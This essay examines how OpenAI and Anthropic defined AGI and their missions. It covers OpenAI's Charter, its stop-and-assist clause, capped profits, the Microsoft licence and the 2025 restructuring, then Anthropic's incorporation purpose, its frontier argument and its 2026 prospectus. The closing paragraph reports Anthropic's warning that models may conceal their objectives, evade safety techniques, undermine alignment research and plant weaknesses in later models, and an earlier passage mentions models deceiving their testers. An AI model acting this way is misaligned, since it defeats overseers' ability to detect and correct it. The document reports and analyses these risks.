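OpenAI has not kept to this definition. Its 2023 post about its plans for AGI repeated the mission but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and work and is closer to the definitions based on cognitive ability. The Charter definition concerns what systems can do, so it does not commit OpenAI to replacing workers. According to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disowned that aim in 2026.

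This vagueness does little harm in a statement of purpose. Willison objects to it in OpenAI's later contract with Microsoft, and the objection applies equally to the Charter's own promise to stop competing with a rival.

### Broad benefits and the duty to humanity

The Charter lists OpenAI's commitments under four headings. Under the first, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It did not explain how much concentration would be undue. That omission is awkward for a company trying to lead the field, because whoever controls the first AGI would probably have a great deal of power, however good their intentions.

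In the same part of the Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It added that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would act to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. OpenAI knew when it wrote this that it would soon have obligations to investors as well. According to its later account of its dispute with Musk, it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars. Two weeks after the Charter appeared, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him that Altman planned to raise money by selling equity with a fixed maximum return.

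The nonprofit's directors have a legally enforceable duty that partly resembles the Charter's duty to humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes duties that the directors owe under Delaware law to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". These duties bind the directors rather than everyone at OpenAI, and they require loyalty to a charitable mission rather than to whatever would be best for humanity.

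For some years the Charter's principles were also contractually binding. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and a law professor, quotes the operating agreement of the for-profit company OpenAI set up in 2019, under which the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit managed that company, so the attorneys general could in principle act against the nonprofit's board if it let profit come first.

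### The stop-and-assist commitment

The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise appears under "Long-term safety", alongside a commitment to do safety research and encourage others to adopt it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

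The reasoning behind this is sound. When two laboratories are close to AGI, each has a reason to skip safety tests, because the other may finish during a month spent on them. If one withdraws, the other has time to run the tests, and may run them faster if the first also lends its researchers and computers.

The suggested trigger fits a race with one clear leader better than a crowded one. Suppose three rival projects each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years. None has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI would not have to help any of them. Yet if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In practice, their chances would tend to rise and fall together because laboratories use similar methods, so the true figure would lie between 40% and 78%. The dangerous final stage could therefore be well under way before any project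 met the condition.

Someone would also have to estimate a rival's chance of success. OpenAI would need to know about the rival's unpublished results, which the rival might hide to protect its lead or exaggerate to attract help. The estimate also depends on what counts as success. A project might be two years from AGI if AGI means outperforming people at most tasks, but ten years away if it means outperforming them at most work, weighted by pay. OpenAI could always conclude that it was closer to AGI than the rival, in which case the commitment would not apply.

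The most subjective condition is that the rival be "value-aligned". The Charter does not specify whose values the rival must share, and OpenAI, which would make the judgement, has a commercial reason to decide against the rival. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had not trusted. Musk told his colleagues in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk had left by the time of the Charter, and the other founders may have viewed DeepMind more favourably. Still, they had set up OpenAI partly to stop DeepMind from winning, so they were poorly placed to judge its values.

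It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do to "stop competing", which might mean cancelling one training run or closing a business. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI interpreted the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got little or nothing.

A merger may need other people's consent, however. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a press account of a dispute between Altman and Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher. Amodei had put preserving the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed to it. As OpenAI was closing its 2019 deal with Microsoft, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. The story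 seems to come at least partly from Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. If it is accurate, then little more than a year after making its promise, OpenAI had agreed to give Microsoft a veto over the most obvious way of keeping it.

The commitment also applies only when OpenAI is behind, and nothing in the Charter requires it to slow down or share its lead when it is ahead. OpenAI had little to give up by making this promise in 2018, when few people thought it was ahead. In December of that year, Musk put its chance of being relevant, compared with DeepMind and Google, at "0%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Keeping the promise would mean giving up much more once OpenAI had large revenues and investors who expected it to win.

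### Technical leadership and the race

OpenAI declared under "Technical leadership" that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough. It had explained on its earlier mission page that being at the forefront would let it influence the conditions under which AGI was created. This reasoning has some merit, because governments and other laboratories listen more to a company with a leading system, and researchers can study the faults of advanced AI only if they have access to it.

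But every laboratory that considers itself responsible can reason the same way. Each then tries to stay ahead of the others for the sake of safety, which produces the race OpenAI wanted to avoid. The Charter deals with this by having OpenAI compete while AGI is distant and cooperate once it is near. The company would have to recognise that AGI is near and then act against its own interests when it has the most to lose, because its staff own shares and its customers depend on its products.

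OpenAI answered part of this objection in its 2023 post. It called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy" and wrote that its best safety work had come from work with its most capable models. It also thought that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities, and that coordination to slow down at critical moments would probably be important. It cited the stop-and-assist clause, its limit on investors' returns and its control by a nonprofit as evidence that its incentives were sound.

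The claim about safety research is plausible, since some faults appear only in capable systems. However, it justifies access to advanced models, not being the first to build them. A company could do the same research some months behind the leader, or on a rival's models if the rival allowed it. The argument that the clause is a safeguard is even weaker, because OpenAI had never had to act on it.

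In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, and they propose shared safety standards. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had presented competition near AGI mainly as a danger. The two positions are compatible if the standards bind every serious competitor, because companies then couldn't gain an advantage by skipping tests. Without such standards, the Charter's concern still applies.

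OpenAI's leaders still have that worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the point "is not to stop progress" but to make sure that the company can understand, align and secure its systems. This policy of controlling its own speed falls well short of a promise to stop competing.

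### Cooperation and publishing

In the Charter's last section, "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide "public goods" that help society prepare for AGI. In 2018 that included publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing in the future, but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

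This looks like a retreat from 2015, when OpenAI's founders strongly encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. The Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes a 2016 tax document in which OpenAI called regularly sharing its research with the public "central to the mission".

OpenAI's leaders had always expected it to become less open, though. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. But he worried that if a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an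 unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe one. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The argument is reasonable, but secrecy makes the stop-and-assist commitment harder to carry out. When laboratories publish less, each can know less about how close the others are to AGI and how carefully they are working.

### The Charter after OpenAI's restructuring

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Willison found that its mission statement and definition of AGI had not changed since at least March 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with California's attorney general required the new public benefit corporation to publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission.

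Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions" the state had obtained. The campaign welcomed it as a renewed promise to stop and assist, but pointed out that the commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco, but the agreement's wording would give the state a much easier case if OpenAI took the Charter down than if it refused to help a rival.

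OpenAI has also adopted newer principles without withdrawing the old ones. OpenAI (2026) kept the AGI mission in its June policy agenda but listed five other principles as guiding its work. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that the April 2026 version does not mention stepping aside for a competitor. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the stop-and-assist commitment, and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

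## 2019 to 2022: capped profits and a licence to "pre-AGI" technology

On 11 March 2019, eleven months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced that it had created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP. Its leaders thought they would need far more money than donors had given the nonprofit. Those donations came to $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which former employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups opposed a later restructuring.

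The main expense was computing power. In 2017 OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, which would take 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. It asked Microsoft to supply them, but a Microsoft executive told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", according to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. OpenAI went to Google instead.

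In its announcement of the new company, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. An ordinary company can sell shares or give them to employees, which a nonprofit cannot, but its investors expect it to pursue their returns. OpenAI knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it designed a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company. That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. For comparison, Vanian (2019) noted that the charity United Way raises $4.6 billion a year.

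### How the cap worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which made the decisions, and investors and employees were the limited partners, who shared the returns. All of them signed agreements stating that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

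Each limited partner negotiated a maximum return in advance, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the maximum was 100 times their investment. A Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, so it could receive at most $1 billion. If its share of OpenAI's profits eventually came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as its progress reduced the risk.

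An exhibit from Musk's lawsuit, described in The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, lists OpenAI's early investors. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation put in $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, and the trust of Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer, $3 million. Michigan's entry has a "target redemption" value of $2 billion. The Next Web treats this as the stake's current value, but it is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is more likely the cap on Michigan's return.

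A hundredfold return works out at about 58% a year for ten years, or 26% a year for twenty. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, likened it to the returns from getting into an exceptionally successful company early. But the first investors had good reason to think they might lose everything. Fortune (2026) reported that Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested at a valuation of $1 billion, said the investment was twice the size of any initial bet he had made in 40 years, and that it was the only one for which he had sent his own investors an apology.

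OpenAI advised investors to view their investment in the for-profit "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The advice appears in the for-profit's operating agreement, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes. If money did lose its importance after AGI, the cap might not matter much, because the nonprofit would gain little from collecting the excess profits and control of the AGI itself would be worth far more.

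### Microsoft's billion dollars

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and announced that the partners would build a computing platform to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft's Azure service became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft also obtained an option to invest a second billion, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft's leaders changed their minds after 2017 for several reasons. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train AI models with Google's. Nadella and Scott decided to invest in OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models, which learn to predict text, was more promising than the alternatives. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer,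 expected most of the return to come from selling computing power if OpenAI succeeded.

OpenAI also had to cover its costs. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. It chose this over building a product, which it described as the obvious option, because that would mean changing its focus.

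OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to spread the benefits of AGI, meaning systems that could outperform people at most work. The deal with Microsoft, its largest investor, also used the term to limit what OpenAI would sell. Microsoft could buy "pre-AGI" technology, such as a model that drafted marketing copy, but not AGI itself.

Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given pre-AGI technology, and would refuse if doing so was contrary to the mission. By his account, then, OpenAI kept some control over dangerous systems that fell short of AGI. But refusing was left to OpenAI's discretion, and would mean turning down income from the company that supplied its computers.

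The contract was not public until it became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI almost word for word as the Charter does, but changes "systems" to "a system". This change would exclude a collection of narrow programs, because no single one of them outperforms people at most work, but it leaves the Charter's other ambiguities in place.

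In OpenAI's announcement of the deal, Brockman described AGI differently from the contract, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system that did most ordinary jobs slightly better than people could meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything, while one that mastered physics, mathematics and composition might still be useless for most paid work. OpenAI had therefore described the limit of Microsoft's licence in two ways, and a real system could easily meet one description but not the other.

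### Who would decide, and what would follow

The nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI wrote on an earlier version of its web page about its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Fortune (2024) quotes the same page as saying that the commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Altman similarly testified to Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

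Accounts differ on what would have happened once the board announced AGI. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft's existing licences would have ended, while GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models. The wording on OpenAI's page fits GeekWire's version better, because it excludes the AGI system from the licences without cancelling those for earlier technology. The difference would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which was going to build products on the earlier models.

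When OpenAI LP began, three of the board's eight members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for it. The other five included Karnofsky and Hoffman. To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes at any time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. This rule would probably also have covered a vote on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, since that vote could take a very valuable technology away from Microsoft, although OpenAI did not mention it as an example.

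Even directors without shares had reasons for and against declaring AGI. Doing so would give the nonprofit control of the technology, but it would also antagonise the company whose computers OpenAI depended on. The AGI itself would presumably run on those computers, since the partners were designing the Azure platform to "scale to AGI". The board might well put off the decision as a result.

The board would also need to know what OpenAI had built. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley found out from Twitter. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman considered the launch a research preview of existing technology, and ChatGPT was nowhere near AGI. Even so, directors who learned of a major product from social media could not have counted on early notice of a system that met the contract's definition of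 AGI.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it could veto some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The memo supports Dario Amodei's account of a merger veto.

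### Capital without control

The case for the 2019 design starts from AGI's potential value. Altman said in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything people could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have that. *Not for Private Gain* defends the design as a way to use market forces without letting them overwhelm the charity's purpose. Investors, who would supply the money that donors had not, could become extremely rich, but they could not own AGI or insist that OpenAI put their returns ahead of its mission.

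Willison's favourite commentary on the arrangement is a hypothetical that the financial columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023. In it, OpenAI's investors wail and gnash their teeth but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to the terms, and the nonprofit's board writes them a cheque for their capped returns. Levine was joking, but this is roughly how the structure was meant to work.

Eight days before the deal became public, Hood wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If a company could succeed by almost any ordinary measure without reaching the cap, its investors had the same reasons to want rapid growth as investors in any other company.

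OpenAI's later growth makes this criticism look less convincing for the first round. Khosla's $50 million was about 5% of the company's $1 billion valuation, and the cap limited its return to $5 billion. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Later fundraising would have reduced an ordinary 5% stake, but even a 1% stake would have been worth about $8.5 billion. Under the cap, about $3.5 billion of that would have gone to the nonprofit, at least on paper.

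Microsoft had a lower multiple but much more money at stake. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times its total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, a footnote described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If the maximum rises by 20% a year, the nonprofit gets nothing from an investment until it has grown faster than that for long enough to exceed the maximum. Nadella pointed out that the return could just as easily have been zero.

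Another weakness of the boundary around AGI was that every product OpenAI could sell was pre-AGI technology, which the deal licensed to Microsoft. In March 2019 OpenAI had intended to focus on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By September 2020 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The following month the companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion more, which they did not disclose until January 2023.

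OpenAI's priorities changed accordingly. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders thought they needed this to justify their next investment. None of this broke the agreement on AGI. But a company that spends years meeting revenue targets may hire different people and take different risks from one that only does research. By the time it builds AGI, it may also be less willing to give up the income.

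### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Most of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, though Cullen O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address.

Their proposal avoids having to define AGI. A company's obligation depends on its annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like an income tax with rising rates:

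| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume a gross world product of $268 trillion. The company donates nothing from the first $268 billion. It donates 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

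OpenAI's cap could be far more generous at that scale, since the nonprofit would get everything above investors' maximum returns. But investors who have reached their maximum gain nothing from further profits. O'Keefe and colleagues set their top rate at 50% so that companies would always have a reason to earn more, because companies without one might try to evade the commitment. They also wanted small payments to begin well before the large ones, to show that a company meant to comply and to test whether the system worked. OpenAI's nonprofit would receive nothing from an investor's share until that investor's returns passed the cap.

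The expected cost of the promise depends on when a company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that, for a company with a 1% chance of such profits, the commitment would have an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when the company was small and eventually made him more than $5 billion. US courts judge such decisions by what directors knew at the time, so a promise that is cheap when made should be lawful even if it later becomes very expensive.

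One objection to the clause is that governments should tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but argued that it is easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority, and that a company can share the money across borders. They responded less convincingly to the worry that companies would find a way around the clause. Profit is easier to measure than AGI, but accountants can move it between years and subsidiaries. OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 profit threshold determined when Microsoft's rights ended rather than how much to give away.

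### The end of the caps

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, arguing that it did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That restriction was largely deliberate in 2019, when OpenAI presented the board's freedom from investors' interests as a safeguard. But OpenAI was now asking investors for far larger sums, and some had reportedly made their money conditional on the removal of the caps.

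OpenAI removed the profit caps in October 2025, when it converted the for-profit into a public benefit corporation after nearly a year of talks with two state attorneys general. The conversion also required Microsoft's consent, under approval rights dating from 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now own the same type of ordinary stock, which has no cap on its value and rises with the company's. When the conversion closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

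Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that the caps would have let investors and employees take $500 billion in total, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the Foundation keeps its 26%:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
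| $30 trillion | $29.5 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with ordinary stock as long as total returns stay below about $676 billion. Above that, it would have done better with the caps, and its loss grows with OpenAI's success. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely's estimate for a world with AGI, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek. In that estimate, OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, and under the old terms Microsoft would receive less than 1% and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. Such forecasts are highly speculative, but OpenAI designed the 2019 structure for this kind of outcome.

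In return for the lost upside, the Foundation received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares it gets. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the change still raised questions about whether the nonprofit was getting a bad deal. The Foundation's stock is worth a great deal even if OpenAI never builds AGI, whereas its old claim on the excess might have been worth nothing. But the Foundation gave up the most in the outcomes it was set up to prepare for, since its purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

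## Anthropic's founding purpose, from 2021 to its 2026 prospectus

Dario Amodei, who thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft had betrayed most of its Charter, left the company in December 2020. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, 14 colleagues, including his sister Daniela, eventually left to join him at Anthropic. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* introduced him as OpenAI's former vice president of research, who had helped develop its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

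Amodei later attributed the departure to two beliefs the group shared. They thought AI systems would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give the systems good values. Anyone who holds both beliefs will expect very capable AI fairly soon and worry about how it behaves.

Anthropic dates its founding to January 2021. Its founders wanted to build systems much like OpenAI's, but they did not make AGI the company's goal in its legal documents. They have mostly used other terms for AGI since.

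### The purpose in the certificate of incorporation

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) from the start, so its certificate of incorporation has to name a public benefit. Willison (2026) compared the versions that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the benefit was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic repeated this later purpose to investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus.

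Neither wording mentions AGI or defines "advanced AI". The change from "improvement" to "long term benefit" broadens the purpose. "Improvement" suggests making things better, so it fits awkwardly with preventing a disaster, which leaves people where they were, while "benefit" covers both. "Long term" also gives directors a reason to make sacrifices now, for example by holding back a profitable model for several months of tests. It could equally be used to excuse present harm, such as job losses, on the grounds that people will be better off later.

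The opening words, which did not change, commit Anthropic to developing advanced AI itself, and to doing so responsibly. Under its Charter, OpenAI could instead fulfil its mission by helping someone else build AGI. Anthropic could pause development and still act within its stated purpose, but it would arguably need to amend its certificate if it stopped building AI permanently.

Anthropic has also described its mission as ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish", according to Contrary Research. Its company page *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Put the mission first" as one of its values and describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". That is stronger than the legal duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is only to balance the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation against other interests.

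### Transformative AI and "powerful AI"

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it was founded because AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and because it was not confident that this would go well. It called such systems transformative AI, using the term much as Karnofsky had, without listing the abilities a system must have.

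Amodei supplied a list in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), under the name "powerful AI". He had in mind a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would.
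- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

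Amodei disliked the term AGI because he found it imprecise and thought it had picked up too much hype and too many associations with science fiction. He suggested "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another alternative. Elsewhere in the essay he objected to AI leaders who talk about the world after AGI as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He considered it dangerous to view a technical goal in religious terms, or to think of companies as shaping the world on their own.

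"Powerful AI" is more precise than AGI in some respects. An assessor could check whether a system works unaided for a week, whereas OpenAI's Charter gives no such figure for "highly autonomous". But "most relevant fields", like the Charter's "most economically valuable work", leaves open how to count. Amodei's standard is higher than the Charter's for expertise but lower for physical work, since a system that excelled at science but couldn't drive or clean might meet his description and fail OpenAI's.

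Unlike the other properties, the one about copies depends on how many chips the owner has. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do about ten million person-years of work in a year. The same model on a few hundred servers would do a tiny fraction of that and would not count as a "country". Including the number of copies makes sense if the concern is AI's effect on the world, but it would be a strange condition in a licence, since a developer could meet it by renting another data centre.

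Amodei could leave these questions open because no payment or right at Anthropic is known to depend on whether powerful AI has arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft needed answers because their contract used AGI to limit a licence.

### The argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic's founders decided to build advanced AI even though they feared it. In *Core Views*, the company justified this mainly by arguing that safety research needs advanced models. Some of the worst problems, such as a system that deceives the people testing it, might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having one AI system criticise another's answers, also work only on large models. Researchers confined to weaker systems might therefore spend years on the wrong problems.

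According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technical development and commercialisation. Sales pay for the computers needed for research, and other companies are more likely to copy the safety practices of a successful rival. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It called this a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

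Critics reply that another strong competitor makes the race worse, whatever its intentions. A company that is a year ahead of everyone else can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still lead. If a new rival is only two months behind, the company loses its lead after two months of testing, even if the rival is just as careful. The newcomer does good overall only if the leader would have wasted the extra time anyway, or if the newcomer's own practices spread widely enough to make up for the lost time.

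Anthropic's plans make this objection harder to dismiss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. Many safety researchers consider that step among the most dangerous, because people may struggle to follow what the systems are doing.

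Anthropic accepted part of the objection early on. It wrote in *Core Views* that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally did not publish work that would advance AI capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for research, and released it to the public only in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and other companies' products had narrowed. The delay was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and took most of the new market. Anthropic could not keep this policy of holding back once it wanted to lead commercially.

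Anthropic's main reply now is that restraint has to be collective. In 2026 Amodei called for "the collective action needed to meet the moment". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that some government action will be necessary, but wants rules to be simple and no more burdensome than they need to be, since regulation can backfire and some sceptics of the risks may turn out to be right. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei went somewhat further on 30 November, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

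The argument for collective restraint has merit, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence. But it does not set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, whose Charter gave a similar reason for staying at the cutting edge. The case for Anthropic depends on whether other companies follow its example, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. Governments were also pressing for such policies at the time, so Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit.

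### The mission and the warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. In a passage quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), it told investors that it wants people to arrive safely in "an era where transformative AI exerts tremendous and potentially decisive influence" across many kinds of human activity. Anthropic presents this era as coming. Its aim is close to OpenAI's aim of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but it includes no threshold that anyone could declare crossed.

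Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people hold this concern even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Seven weeks earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over the risk and left the AI industry. Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

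Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a model with the wrong goals could therefore undermine the work meant to detect those goals, or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

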